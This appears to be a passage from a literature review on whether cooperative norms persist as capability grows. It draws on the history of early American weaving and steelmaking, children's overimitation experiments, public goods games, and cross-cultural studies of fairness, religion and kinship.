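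Early American weaving roughly followed this course. The Boston Manufacturing Company earned over $200 a year from each patented loom it ran, but it could charge another mill only a single fee of $15 for the right to build one. It therefore had little reason to guard its designs, and after a few years it mostly stopped selling licences. Mechanics visited one another's shops and copied what they saw. By 1835 a yard of coarse cloth took 8.3 minutes of labour, down from 39.6 on a handloom. But power looms had replaced hand weaving by 1833, and inventors patented all the significant advances of the 1840s and 1850s.

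The American makers of Bessemer steel, a cheap steel used for rails, followed a similar path. Their engineers met often and pooled what they knew, in one member's words, "as a band of loving brothers". In 1877 their steel took more than half of the rail market for the first time. That year the existing mills formed a new patent pool and closed it to newcomers.

Mesoudi and colleagues' model also predicts that success can end sharing, though for a different reason, since the secrets themselves become more valuable. Bessen and Nuvolari studied only three industries, which they picked because sharing had occurred there, so these cases can't show how common sharing was. Still, in weaving and steel the norm of openness did not outlast the growth in capability it had helped bring about. This counts against fidelity, at least for norms that people follow mainly because they benefit from doing so.

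### Larger networks and more trust

*Innovation in the collective brain* (Muthukrishna and Henrich, 2016) makes a broader argument for the importance of norms. It argues that people connected by social learning act as a collective brain, which innovates through lucky accidents, new combinations of old ideas and small improvements, rather than through a few geniuses whose ideas trickle down to the masses. The rate of innovation depends on how many people are connected, how accurately they learn from one another and how much their knowledge and practices differ. *What makes us smart* (Henrich and Muthukrishna, 2023) adds that political, legal and scientific institutions can turn "mindless mobs into wise crowds" by shaping how people handle information.

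If they are right, norms that let strangers meet, speak honestly and disagree should speed up invention. But in Mesoudi and colleagues' simulation of competing groups, sharing was *less* likely to evolve in larger populations, so a growing society may need better ways to reward sharers or punish hoarders to benefit from its size. The thesis is also about how connected people are rather than how good they are, so an empire that conquers its neighbours and builds roads between them may connect more people than a peaceful village does.

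In *Trust and Innovation within the Firm* (2021), the economist Kieu-Trang Nguyen tried to measure the effect of one such disposition, trust. She matched 5,753 chief executives to 3,598 public companies in the United States and to 700,000 patents from 2000 to 2011. She couldn't ask the executives how much they trusted people, so she used old census records to infer their ancestry from their surnames, then assigned each executive the average trust level for that ancestry. She told Kellogg Insight that immigrants bring many of their beliefs with them and pass them on to their children.

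Nguyen then studied companies that changed their chief executive. When the new executive's inherited trust was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between people in the sample, the company went on to produce about 6% more patents. She got a similar figure in a separate comparison based on how much people of an executive's background trust people of the inventors' backgrounds. Her thesis, *Essays on firms, innovation, and culture*, traces the gain to higher-quality patents. This fits the idea that researchers attempt riskier projects if they don't expect their boss to mistake failure for laziness.

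Comparing a company before and after a change of leader controls for many differences between companies, but it can't fully rule out that ancestry brings other traits along with trust. Hsu, Teoh and Yan (2025), in *The Face Value of CEOs*, found more and better patents at firms whose chief executives have more trustworthy-looking faces, though this doesn't show whether those executives deserve the trust. Both studies concern trust inside companies that use patents to keep rivals out. They support the claim that some cooperative dispositions help invention, but an effect of 6% is compatible with many inventive people trusting hardly anyone.

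### How much morality does invention need?

Slave economies and dictatorships are an obvious problem for the more optimistic argument that invention needs a free and decent society, and that any people who become very powerful must therefore already have become fairly good. Nazi Germany built the first long-range ballistic missile, the V-2, with the forced labour of concentration camp prisoners. The Soviet Union launched the first artificial satellite in 1957.

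The optimist can reply that both regimes drew on science published in freer countries, and that repression did hold them back in some fields. For example, Soviet authorities banned the teaching of genetics in 1948, and Soviet biology suffered for years. But the ban harmed biology by stopping biologists from telling one another the truth about heredity. Soviet rocket engineers, who could pool their results inside a secret programme, did very well. This resembles the model of competing groups, in which members share with their own side to beat the other.

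The New England mechanics are an even plainer example. They were generous with one another and lived in a republic with elections and courts, but the cotton on their looms came mostly from Southern plantations, where enslaved people grew and picked it. The mechanics' openness made cloth cheaper to weave, and cheaper cloth increased demand for cotton.

Broader morality may still affect the speed of invention. A society that keeps millions of people enslaved and illiterate loses whatever they would have invented, and on the collective-brain view that loss could be very large. This is a reason to expect unjust societies to invent more slowly, but not to stop inventing. Inventors seem to need honest reporting from each other and some reward for openness, and safeguards can supply some of the honesty. In Cornwall, for example, the mines kept the counters that recorded each engine's strokes in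 locked boxes.

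## Experiments on how children learn skills and norms

The mathematical modellers assume that a boy who copies the best hunter's arrows also copies his views on revenge. Psychologists can check what real children copy. A child who imitates an adult closely may learn a technique and a rule of conduct together, long before she can judge, as a Cornish engineer could, whether the rule is in her interest.

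### The norm psychology hypothesis

Chudek and Henrich (2011), in *Culture–gene coevolution, norm-psychology and the emergence of human prosociality*, proposed that humans have evolved a *norm psychology*, a set of mental dispositions for detecting, adopting and enforcing the norms of their community. In their account, once our ancestors depended on toolmaking, fire and cooking methods that nobody could have invented alone, natural selection favoured children who learned well from others. Members of a group copied the same people and became more alike, so each benefited from doing what the others did, such as using the same gesture to warn of a viper. Groups also began to punish or think badly of people who broke with local practice. Selection then favoured people who noticed the local rules, felt ashamed to break them and condemned others who did.

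If the ability to learn norms grew out of the ability to learn skills, we would expect children to mix the two. They would copy adults in more detail than a task requires, treat an arbitrary way of doing something as the right way, and object when others do it differently. Children in every society would do this, though the rules they learn would differ. The rules need not be kind or useful, since punishment and concern for reputation can each sustain almost any norm. Chudek and Henrich mention food taboos and rules about clothing as examples.

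### Copying useless steps

The best-known evidence comes from experiments with puzzle boxes. *Cultural Variation in the Use of Overimitation by the Aka and Ngandu* (Berl and Hewlett, 2015) traces this work to an experiment by Horner and Whiten (2005) with captive chimpanzees and three- and four-year-old children from two British nurseries. A person took a reward out of a box in a series of steps, some of which did nothing. When the chimpanzees could see that a step had no effect, they skipped it and reached the reward sooner. The children copied the useless steps anyway. Lyons and colleagues later named this *overimitation* and proposed that children automatically assume that whatever an adult does on purpose is a necessary part of how the object works.

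Children in a laboratory might copy because they think the adult wants them to. To rule this out, Whiten, Allan and colleagues (*Social Learning in the Real-World*, 2016) put a transparent puzzle box among the hands-on exhibits at Edinburgh Zoo. An experimenter posing as a visitor slid out a bolt on top of the box and poked a rod into the hole beneath it, which achieved nothing. She then opened a door at the front, took out a note and laughed as she read it. Of 100 visitors who watched her and then got the note out themselves, 84 copied some or all of the useless steps. Only 18 of 121 visitors who had not watched her did anything similar. Adults copied about as much as children.

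Overimitation matters for norms because real techniques come mixed with customs. A girl who learned to make nardoo bread from her elders would have seen some steps that removed the poison and others that may have been matters of custom, such as who ground the seeds or who ate first. If she copied everything, she learned the recipe and the customs together without having to know which was which. In the models of prestige, a norm spreads with a skill only if admired people happen to hold it more often than others do. Overimitation, the most direct evidence for joint transmission, doesn't depend on who holds the norm more often, because children copy technique and convention alike.

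But poking a rod into a box is not yet a norm, because nobody expects it of the child or disapproves if she stops. Whether overimitation transmits norms as well as habits depends on why children do it.

### Why children copy

*The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* found evidence that children copy useless steps even when they don't think the steps work. The experiment used familiar objects so that children could easily see which steps mattered, yet 62% of them copied at least one unnecessary step. Older children copied more. Children who copied a step also rated it sillier than children who left it out did, so they are unlikely to have thought it was necessary. These results count against the proposal by Lyons and colleagues that children copy useless steps because they think the steps work, in which case they would simply be learning a technique badly.

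Legare and colleagues explain such copying by proposing that a child copies a sequence of actions more closely when she takes the whole sequence as a custom than when she looks for a physical reason for each step. Rizvanović, Király and Sebanz (2025), in *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation*, review experiments that fit this idea. Children aged three to six copied more of the useless steps when an adult presented them as a convention than as a means to an end. They also copied more faithfully after watching two people perform the same actions side by side than after watching one person perform them twice, perhaps because something several people do looks more like a custom.

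In their own experiment, Rizvanović and colleagues expected 101 children of the same ages to copy a useless step more often if two adults had performed it together to reach a shared goal. But the children copied it about as often when one adult had performed it alone.

The idea that children see the steps as customs also doesn't explain why they copy some steps more than others. In *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, Schleihauf and Hoehl (2021) showed five-year-olds how to fish a marble out of a transparent box with a magnetic rod. The useless steps included pushing a lever and a button on the box, clapping, and tapping the rod on one's palm. They estimated that children had about a 56% chance of copying a useless step that touched the box and about a 10% chance of copying one that didn't. A child who only wanted to follow a custom, or to be like the adult, should have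 clapped too. Schleihauf and Hoehl suggest that children quickly copy anything that looks as though it might work, and stop to think only when a step obviously can't work or when they learn of an easier way. After thinking, they still copy the step if they see it as a custom or want to be like the person who showed them.

If this is right, customs that look like part of a technique should spread most easily along with it. A boy might copy a hunter's pointless twist of his bowstring more readily than the hunter's prayer before shooting, unless somebody tells him that saying the prayer is what hunters do.

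### Telling a puppet that he is wrong

Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *The Sources of Normativity*, looked for clearer signs that young children think there are right and wrong ways to do things. An adult taught 24 three-year-olds and 24 two-year-olds in Germany a game she called "daxing", in which the player uses a bat to push a block across a board into a gutter. She also tipped the board so that the block slid into the gutter, and treated this as a mistake. A puppet then said it was going to dax, but tipped the board instead.

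Many three-year-olds corrected Max, with protests such as "No! It does not go like this!" They rarely did so in a comparison task, in which the adult had presented both actions as equally good. The two-year-olds also objected more when Max made a mistake, but they mostly gave him orders instead of saying he was doing it wrong.

In a further experiment, 24 other three-year-olds learned a game with building blocks. Max then announced either that he would join the game or that he would build instead, and in both cases he used the blocks for ordinary building. The children protested far more when he had said he would play. They understood that the game's rule applied only to someone who was playing.

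Pushing the block and tipping the board both got the block into the gutter, so the children were not defending the only method that worked. They had learned a technique and a norm from the same short demonstration. The adult had helped them, though, by naming the correct action and marking the other as a mistake. *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language* reports an experiment without such language, in which children still inferred a norm.

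Critics doubt that we can learn much about social norms from a game. *Developing an understanding of social norms and games* argues that the rules in these experiments define the game, whereas social norms guide how people treat each other and remain open to negotiation. A hunter who hides his kill breaks a norm but has still hunted, whereas someone who tips the board is arguably not daxing. Brandl, Esken and colleagues (2015), in *Young children’s protest*, also question how much a child's protest reveals about her grasp of norms. Some of the protest in Rakoczy and colleagues' experiment reflected boldness, since the children who objected most had also been more willing to help Max with simple practical mistakes beforehand.

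### Norms that cost something

A child gives up nothing by correcting a puppet, but following a norm that restrains people usually means giving something up. Children seem to take on norms of this second kind several years later. Researchers have compared children's sharing in many societies, and House and colleagues (2020) studied how children in eight societies respond to information about norms. Lew-Levy, Maurits and colleagues (2026), in *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms*, report from this line of research that differences in generosity between societies begin to widen at about seven to ten years of age. At around the same age, children adjust their sharing when someone draws their attention to a norm. For example, German children aged six to nine knew the norm but did not fully hold the value behind it, since they were more likely to share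 when an experimenter told them to share as they thought they *ought* to than when she told them to share as they wished.

Lew-Levy and colleagues studied BaYaka foragers and Bandongo fisher-farmers, who live side by side in the Republic of the Congo. Each of 179 children and adults could keep two sweets or give one to an anonymous person, who was from their own group in one round and from the other group in another. Children learned the rules for sharing with both groups in middle childhood, although the researchers had expected them to learn the rules for their own group first.

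Researchers also asked 66 adults how they had learned to share. Most BaYaka described watching and imitating others, while most Bandongo said that someone had explained it to them. A BaYaka mother shows her children how to divide the evening meal, then sends them with plates to particular neighbours, so they learn to serve food and share it at the same time. A norm taught through explanation is easier to separate from the skill, because an adult can show a child how to fish without explaining who should get the fish.

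Children can also pick up new norms without learning a new skill. *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms* describes children who, after only brief exposure to an unfamiliar social setting, adapt to how generously people there behave. This would help a newcomer fit in, but children who adapt so easily may also give up the norms they arrived with, which would make those norms less likely to be passed on faithfully.

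### Copying from good and bad people

Children might protect themselves from bad norms by refusing to learn from bad people. Schleihauf and Hoehl tested this in the marble experiment. Before the children saw the box, one experimenter tore up another's drawing and threw it away, and a third comforted the victim and gave her a new picture to colour. Either the helper or the wrongdoer then demonstrated how to use the box, including four useless steps. Both left the room before the child's turn so that the child would not feel pressure from them.

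Children performed an average of 2.1 useless steps after watching the helper and 1.6 after watching the wrongdoer, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Children who had seen no demonstration performed 0.6. Those who had watched one experimenter then saw the other take out a marble directly, and the averages fell to 1.2 for children who had first watched the helper and 1.0 for those who had first watched the wrongdoer. Only the children who had first watched the helper still performed clearly more useless steps than children who had seen no demonstration. Schleihauf and Hoehl take this as a sign that children begin to consider a person's character once they know another way to get the marble. That evidence is weak because the helper-first and wrongdoer-first groups did not differ significantly.

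Three-year-olds seem to care whether a person follows local customs. Oláh and Király (2019), in *Young Children Selectively Imitate Models Conforming to Social Norms*, showed 45 of them videos of two people. One cut paper with scissors and ate with a fork, while the other cut a banana with scissors and combed her hair with a fork. Each then built a small tower in a slightly different way. Twelve children built the tower their own way, and of the 33 who clearly followed one of the two people, 26 followed the one who used tools in the usual way.

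In this experiment, norms affected which technique the children learned. A tribe might reject a useful method because the stranger who brings it has unfamiliar table manners, and a child might accept a cruel method from a well-mannered neighbour. The experiments used different tasks and ages, so we can't conclude from them whether manners generally matter more to children than kindness. They do suggest that a child who copies a skilled adult is likely to accept whatever else that adult teaches, even if it is harmful.

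### Children who skip the useless steps

By 2015, experimenters had found overimitation among children in Western cities, San children in southern Africa and Aboriginal children in Australia, and some had called it a universal human trait. Berl and Hewlett objected that these San and Aboriginal communities had lived under heavy Western influence for generations. They tested two neighbouring peoples in the Central African Republic, the Aka, who are rainforest hunter-gatherers, and the Ngandu, who are farmers.

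In one experiment, a local man tapped both sides of a transparent box, opened a useless door on top and tapped the barrier beneath it. He then slid open the front door and took out a piece of bubble gum. Of the 15 Aka children aged four to seven who got the gum out after watching him, 60% left out every useless step. Only 15% of 13 Ngandu children did so, and none of the British children of similar age in earlier experiments. The samples are small, so the true figure for Aka children could plausibly be anywhere from about 32% to 84%.

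Aka adults copied the useless steps almost as reliably as the British children did, so the Aka apparently acquire the habit later. Berl and Hewlett had noted beforehand that Ngandu children go to school and learn to respect their elders, either of which might encourage close copying. Close copying may therefore depend partly on upbringing, not only on a disposition that all humans share.

Aka children still learn demanding norms about sharing. Lew-Levy and colleagues cite research in which Aka adults withheld food from children who refused to share, gossiped about them, insulted them or hit them. Evidently, a society can pass on strong norms to children who rarely overimitate. This weakens the claim that one copying process transmits both skills and norms, at least in early childhood, because punishment and gossip can teach children to share without teaching them any practical skills.

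### Is norm psychology itself learned?

Heyes (2023), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, accepts that norms are crucial to human cooperation but doubts that genetic evolution gave people special mental mechanisms for them. In her view, much of our everyday compliance relies on general forms of learning that we inherit genetically and share with many other animals. A child who learns that grabbing food brings a scolding may stop grabbing, much as a dog would. Humans also reason about rules and comment on whether others follow them. Heyes proposes that children develop this ability, which she calls a "cognitive gadget", from general reasoning and an understanding of other minds, by interacting with the people who raise them. Reading is similar, since people have to learn it and nobody thinks that humans evolved a special instinct for it.

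Nativists hold that the mental equipment for norms is genetic, and Heyes sets out the evidence they rely on. Every known culture has norms. Children follow and enforce them early, apparently without being taught. People often obey them even when nobody is watching and they have nothing to gain, as adults do in anonymous games for money. A nativist can argue that a three-year-old who corrects Max after a short demonstration has had no time to learn from reward and punishment that tipping the board is wrong.

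However, that child has already spent three years among adults who comment on how to hold a spoon and where to put shoes. She may have learned from them that there are right and wrong ways to do things, and then applied this to daxing. In *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, Sauciuc and Persson (2023) criticise a related theory of human cooperation for assuming that abilities that appear early in life are universal and owe little to culture. They add that psychologists rely too heavily on Western children. All the children who met Max came from German day-care centres.

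Heyes says the two sides rarely test their theories against each other, and offers her own theory as a framework for such tests. The most useful evidence would come from children who hear very little talk about rules. If they still enforced arbitrary norms at the age of three, that would be strong evidence against her theory. The Aka results fit her view that upbringing shapes social learning, but a nativist could also accept them, because a child may be disposed to learn norms without being disposed to copy useless steps.

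If Heyes is right, norms are more fragile than the nativists suppose, because parents, teachers and lawmakers would have to pass on to each generation both the rules and the ability to understand and enforce them. A society could fail at this and still keep its technical skills, since people can test those directly. If the nativists are right, children whose upbringing is badly disrupted will still be ready to adopt norms from the people around them, although these may not be their parents' norms.

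## Experiments on copying and cooperation among adults

A child who has learned a norm from her elders may drop it as an adult if she notices that people who ignore it do better. The models of payoff-biased transmission predict that she will, at least if following the norm leaves her worse off. Researchers can test this on a small scale by paying adults to play games in which they see what other players do and earn.

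### The public goods game

Most of these experiments use some version of the *public goods game*. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* (Burton-Chellew and Guérin, 2022) used a typical version. Four players each receive 20 units of money and privately decide how many to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiply the pot by 1.6 and divide it equally among all four players, including any who contributed nothing. If everyone puts in all 20 units, the pot grows from 80 to 128 and each player ends up with 32, compared with 20 if nobody contributes.

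Suppose three players contribute everything and the fourth, Anna, contributes nothing. The pot of 60 grows to 96, so each player receives 24. Anna also keeps her original 20 units, so she ends up with 44, compared with the 32 she would have had if she had contributed everything. Whatever the others do, she gets back only 0.4 of each unit she puts in, while the other three gain 1.2 between them.

Everyone receives the same share of the pot, so the highest earner in a group is always the player who contributed least. Anyone who copies the most successful member of her own group therefore copies its least cooperative member. Someone who compares whole groups would instead learn to cooperate, because members of a fully cooperative group earn 32 each and members of a fully selfish one earn 20.

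### Watching the successful

*Social learning and the demise of costly cooperation in humans* (Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West, 2017) varied what players could learn about one another. In the comparison treatment, 288 people received no information between rounds. In other treatments, with 48 people each, players saw information about their own group. Eight further treatments, with 24 people each, tested forms of social learning, including learning from common behaviour and from successful players.

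Social information never raised cooperation and usually lowered it. Players cooperated least when they could see how successful people behaved, because they preferred to copy those people, who contributed less, rather than common behavior. By the final round, the median contribution was below 3 units out of 20 in every treatment with information. It was zero in five of the eight social learning treatments, meaning that at least half the players gave nothing, though a few may still have been generous. Each of the eight treatments had only 24 people, so the differences among them are less certain than the general decline.

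These players used social learning mainly to earn more, although many researchers had argued that social learning made human societies cooperative by favouring cooperation where genetic selection did not. *Social learning strategies and cooperative behaviour* reports a similar result from an online experiment, in which contributions were more consistent with copying high earners than with copying prestigious people or the majority. But a simulation based on that experiment suggested that players' general willingness to cooperate before they started affected the outcome more than whom they copied.

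### People who copy the majority

Some people do not look at others' earnings before deciding what to do. Molleman, van den Berg and Weissing (2014), in *Consistent individual differences in human social learning strategies*, had 128 people in groups of eight choose between two crops on an imaginary farm. In one game, one crop yielded more on average, as a better arrow would. In the other three, a player's earnings depended on what the others planted, and one of these games was a dilemma like the public goods game. Before each choice, players could pay a small fee to see their neighbours' latest decisions, their earnings, or both.

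Players asked about earnings in 61% of their requests when they were looking for the better crop, but in only 40% when they faced the social dilemma. This suggests that people treat techniques and social behaviour somewhat differently. Yet many individuals barely distinguished between them. Some asked about earnings in most of their requests in all four games, and others rarely asked about earnings in any. Both types were several times more common than they would have been if people had chosen independently in each game. People who checked earnings for the crop problem but ignored them in the social games were no more common than expected by chance.

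These habits affect how well a group cooperates. In *Focus on the success of others leads to selfish behavior*, van den Berg, Molleman and Weissing (2015) classified 200 people by what they asked to see. A month later they invited 160 of them back and formed 16 groups of majority-watchers, 8 groups of success-watchers and 8 mixed groups. In the first round, 36% of people in the majority-watching groups and 35% in the success-watching groups cooperated. Over 20 rounds, the majority-watching groups cooperated considerably more and earned more.

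The majority-watchers only partly behaved like the conformists in the mathematical models. Cooperators were more likely to continue if they saw many others cooperating, but those who had not cooperated switched to cooperation about 35% of the time, however many cooperators they saw. Their groups settled at intermediate levels of cooperation, whereas groups of strict conformists would have moved towards everyone or no one cooperating.

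In a simulation by Molleman and colleagues, a superior crop was more likely to take over when half the group always copied success and the other half always copied the majority than when everyone used each strategy half of the time. The success-copiers adopted the crop early, and the others followed once it was common. Selfish behaviour spread in the same way when the simulated group faced a social dilemma. A society could therefore become better at adopting inventions and worse at keeping costly norms without any change in what its members value.

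### Moving to the group that punishes

In *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach, 2006), 84 participants played a public goods game for 30 rounds. In each round, they chose between a group whose members could pay to punish or reward each other after seeing who had contributed, and a group without that option. After every round, they saw what people in both groups had contributed and earned.

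Only about a third of the players joined the punishing group at first, but more than 90% had joined by the end. They contributed nearly everything they had, while contributions in the other group fell almost to zero. Many players who had given little before they moved began to give generously at once, and some also began to punish. Punishing cost money and newcomers could have left it to others, so copying successful players probably doesn't explain why some newcomers punished.

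The four-player example shows how punishment could make the same habit of following success help cooperation. Anna earned 44 by withholding, while the others earned 24 each. Suppose each of them spends three units on punishing her, and each unit spent takes three from her. She loses 27 and ends up with 17, while they keep 21 each. She is now the poorest member of the group and would have done better to contribute and earn 32. If she contributes from then on, nobody has to pay for punishment, and the group does much better than one in which everyone withholds.

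Copying successful people erodes a costly norm within a group that cannot enforce it, but copying successful groups can spread an institution that does enforce it. Boyd and Richerson modelled this second process as cultural group selection by imitation. The institution spreads much as a good technique does, because people adopt it after seeing its results.

Those results were unusually easy to see in the experiment, though, because players could compare the two groups' earnings after every round. They could also switch groups at no cost. A villager who envies a neighbouring kingdom's courts can't be sure that the courts made the kingdom rich, and he may have no way to move there.

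### Punishing the generous

People can also punish cooperators. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the public goods game with 1,120 participants, mostly students, in 16 cities from Boston to Muscat. Groups of four played ten rounds with punishment allowed and ten without. Each unit a player spent on punishment took three from the player punished, as in Anna's case.

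Participants everywhere punished people who contributed less than they did. In some cities they also often punished people who contributed as much or more, which the researchers called antisocial punishment. This was rare in Boston and common in Athens and Muscat. When punishment was possible, players contributed an average of about 18 of their 20 units in Boston and fewer than 6 in Athens.

Some of this punishment was probably revenge by people who had been punished earlier and guessed that the high contributors had done it. It was more common in places where surveys found more tolerance of tax evasion and similar cheating, and where the rule of law was weaker. Correlations across 16 cities can't establish what caused the difference, and students in one city don't represent a whole country.

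Still, the rules of the game were the same in every city, and they supported cooperation only where players broadly agreed about who deserved punishment. A society that copies another's courts or police without that agreement may repeat the mistake of the explorers who copied only the visible steps of making nardoo bread. Gürerk and colleagues' result suggests that people may well move towards institutions that visibly work, but the same institutions can fail elsewhere, or be used to attack the people they were supposed to protect.

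### Losing a norm or learning a game?

All of this assumes that players who contribute are following a norm or acting on a value, which Burton-Chellew and Guérin doubt. In their view, most players want to earn money, start out confused about how to do so, and contribute less as they learn. The rival explanation for the decline is that most players are *conditional cooperators*, who want to do their fair share as long as others do, and who contribute less when others give less than they had hoped.

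The two explanations are hard to separate because experimenters usually show players both their own earnings and other people's contributions. Burton-Chellew and Guérin separated them by varying what they showed 616 participants, mostly students, in Lausanne. Over nine rounds, average contributions fell from 49% to 18% of the endowment among players who saw only their own earnings, and from 47% to 29% among those who saw only what others had contributed. Contributions in the latter group did not fall significantly faster than among players who saw neither. They fell faster when players saw their earnings as well as others' contributions, although anyone who understood the rules could have calculated their earnings without being shown them.

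Before the main game, the participants played one round with computers that chose at random. Contributing could not help anybody, yet 82% put something in, and the average contribution was 41% of their money. Only a quarter of all participants knew that the most profitable choice in a single round doesn't depend on what others do.

In an experiment that Burton-Chellew and West (2022) describe in *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games*, players put coins into a virtual "black box" that paid uncertain returns, without knowing that they were in a public goods game with one another. Contributions began at 40–50% and fell to about 15% by the sixteenth round, much as they did when players knew about the game.

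There is also evidence for conditional cooperation. In *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding in Public Goods Experiments*, Fischbacher and Gächter (2010) asked players to say in advance how much they would give for each average amount the others might give. Many said they would give more if others did, but slightly less than the others' average. People like this can drive contributions down even if they all understand the game. For example, if everyone gives 90% of what the others gave in the previous round, contributions that start at 49% fall to 21% by the ninth round, which is close to what happened in Lausanne.

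Defenders of this view can also object that people may, out of habit, treat a computer as they would a person. Burton-Chellew and West concede that games with computers can't rule this out, which is one reason they favour the black box. In van den Berg and colleagues' experiment, participants who watched the majority also behaved partly as conditional cooperators would, because they kept cooperating when they saw others do so.

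The Lausanne experiment is good evidence that learning causes much of the decline, because it kept the game the same and changed only what players saw. It is weaker evidence that people don't care about fairness. Asked afterwards about their motives, 54% said they had wanted to make as much money as possible, but 28% had wanted to avoid unequal outcomes and 12% had wanted to help the group even at their own expense.

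The dispute affects what these games can tell us about fidelity. A player who contributed by mistake and then stopped was correcting an error, and had not been following a norm. A conditional cooperator who stops may still value fairness as much as before and have changed only her opinion of the other players. Under either explanation, a fall in contributions does not show that anyone abandoned a value.

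### From an hour to centuries

Laboratory games show how people use a particular piece of information better than they show how a norm fares over generations. Molleman and colleagues warn against reading too much into their results because their players could not favour older or more respected people or teach one another, and because the experimenters explained how each game worked, which rarely happens in life.

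Real societies may also lose norms that require personal sacrifice much more slowly, because people find it harder to see that breaking a norm benefits them. In Burton-Chellew and West's groups of twelve, where black-box players had more trouble detecting the effect of their own choices, they still contributed about half their coins on average after 16 rounds and just over a quarter after 40. A herder who grazes too many animals on a common pasture may need years to find out whether he has gained by it, and drought or disease can obscure the effect.

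Teaching might slow the loss further. Chaudhuri, Graziano and Maitra (2006) had each laboratory "generation" of players leave written advice for the next. When the experimenter read the advice aloud, so that all the players knew everyone had heard it, contributions were high and fewer people withheld. Most of the advice urged people to contribute, and it made the new players more optimistic about one another. Such advice is more like the way parents and preachers pass on norms than a table of other people's earnings is. But each generation played only one short game, and none acquired a new technique that made cheating more profitable.

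People also bring norms into the laboratory. The players in Boston and Athens faced the same payoffs for the same number of rounds but still behaved very differently at the end. An hour of play was too short to create or remove those differences, so they must come from the players' lives outside the experiment.

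## Comparisons across societies

Researchers have compared how people in many societies treat strangers with how they trade, worship and marry. People in societies with more trade tend to be fairer to strangers, but these comparisons provide much less evidence about whether the trade or the fairness came first.

### Fairness games in fifteen societies

Henrich and colleagues (2010), in *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*, ran three games in 15 societies, including Hadza hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, wage workers in Ghana's capital, Accra, and people in rural Missouri. In each game, a player divided a sum worth roughly a day's local wage with an anonymous person from the same community.

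In the dictator game, one player divides the money as he likes. In the ultimatum game, the other player can refuse the offer, and then neither gets anything. The third game adds a bystander, who receives half the sum being divided and can give up a fifth of it to take three times that amount from the divider.

The researchers measured dependence on trade by the share of calories each household bought rather than grew, hunted or fished. The Hadza bought almost none of their food, and the people in Accra and Missouri bought nearly all of it. The researchers estimated that someone who bought all her food and belonged to a world religion (Christianity or Islam) would offer more than someone who bought none and did not belong to one. The difference was about a fifth of the money in the dictator and ultimatum games and about a tenth in the third game. Societies' average offers in the dictator game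 ranged from about a quarter of the money to nearly half, so a difference of a fifth covers most of that range. The link with religion did not appear in every measure.

In bargaining experiments, people in larger communities were more willing to refuse low offers or pay to punish the people who made them. This may be because gossip is enough to keep people honest in a village, while a cheat in a city can find people who haven't heard of him.

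Fifteen societies is a small sample, and the games may not mean the same thing in each. A shopkeeper in Accra deals in cash with strangers every day and probably has a rule for it. A Hadza hunter may keep most of the money and still share every large animal he kills, because he has learned to share meat in front of other people but has never learned a rule for dividing coins in private. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2021) note in *The Origins and Psychology of Human Cooperation* that some groups cooperate only in warfare and fishing, while others just downstream cooperate only in building houses and holding rituals. A low offer in a cash game is therefore weak evidence that people are selfish in general. The results better support the narrower claim that people who live by trade have norms suited to dealing with strangers. The share of food that people buy also measures trade, not weapons or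 other technology.

### Gods who watch and punish

Christians and Muslims believe in a god who watches how people treat each other and punishes wrongdoing. Such a belief might make people treat others fairly even when those others live too far away to gossip about them or call the police. Lang, Purzycki and colleagues (2019), in *Moralizing gods, impartiality and religious parochialism across 15 societies*, tested this idea with 2,228 people, including foragers, herders, farmers and wage labourers. They called a god "moralizing" if believers thought it cared how people treat each other, even if it was not a supreme god or a creator.

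In one of the games, a player sat alone with 30 coins, two cups and a two-coloured die. Before each roll, he chose a cup in his head. If the die showed one colour, he was supposed to put a coin in that cup, and if it showed the other, in the other cup. Nobody could catch an individual player cheating, but honest players would put about 15 coins in each cup on average, so the researchers could detect favouritism across a group. The money in a cup might go to the player himself, to someone of his religion in his own community or far away, or to a distant person of another religion.

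The researchers scored each player's belief in a watching and punishing god from 0 to 1. Players with the highest score had 26% higher odds of putting a coin in a distant fellow believer's cup than players with the lowest score when the other cup was their own, and 22% higher odds when it belonged to a neighbour. This is a modest effect. A player who would otherwise have given 14 of the 30 coins to the distant believer would give about 16. In a dictator game with ten coins, the same difference in belief was associated with about one extra coin for the distant believer. Belief that the god *rewards* people made no such difference.

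It is less clear whether the belief helps people of other religions. In the dice game, players who believed in a punishing god did not reliably give more to outsiders at their own expense. In the dictator game they did, but only after the researchers allowed for how close and similar players felt to the outsiders. When players chose between a distant fellow believer and an outsider, stronger belief went with more money for the outsider at Christian sites and less at the others, though Lang and colleagues caution that they had too few sites to be sure. They had also picked outsiders who were not in conflict with the players' communities, so we can infer little from the results about how believers treat enemies, the people who most need protection from a society's weapons.

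Lang and colleagues also tried to test whether belief causes generosity. They reminded some players of the god, for example by having them play inside a temple or on a cloth printed with religious images. These players gave no more to distant believers than players who had no reminder. One reason may be that many players were already splitting the money about evenly. Another may be that the labels on the cups mentioned religion, which could have reminded everyone. The link between belief and fairness to distant believers therefore remains a correlation.

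### Cousins, clans and trust in strangers

*The Church, intensive kinship, and global psychological variation* (Schulz, Bahrami-Rad and colleagues, 2019) proposes that trust in strangers originates in family life. In its account, mobile hunter-gatherers keep ties with many distant relatives, who can help when disaster strikes at home. The rise of farming gave people land to defend and work to organise, which favoured clans, obedience to elders and, often, marriage between cousins. People in such families learn to be loyal to their own group and are less inclined to apply the same rules to everyone.

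If this is right, farming, one of the largest gains in know-how, changed people's norms but made them less impartial. The new norms suited farmers' needs, but strangers might have been worse off under them.

Schulz and colleagues argue that the medieval Western Church, which became the Roman Catholic Church, undid much of this in Europe. It banned cousin marriage and gradually widened the ban, which reached sixth cousins early in the second millennium. It also forbade polygamy and legal adoption, so many lineages died out for lack of legitimate heirs, and it often required newly married couples to set up their own household. By 1500 much of Europe consisted of small households without clans. People who could no longer rely on a clan had to work, trade and live with non-relatives.

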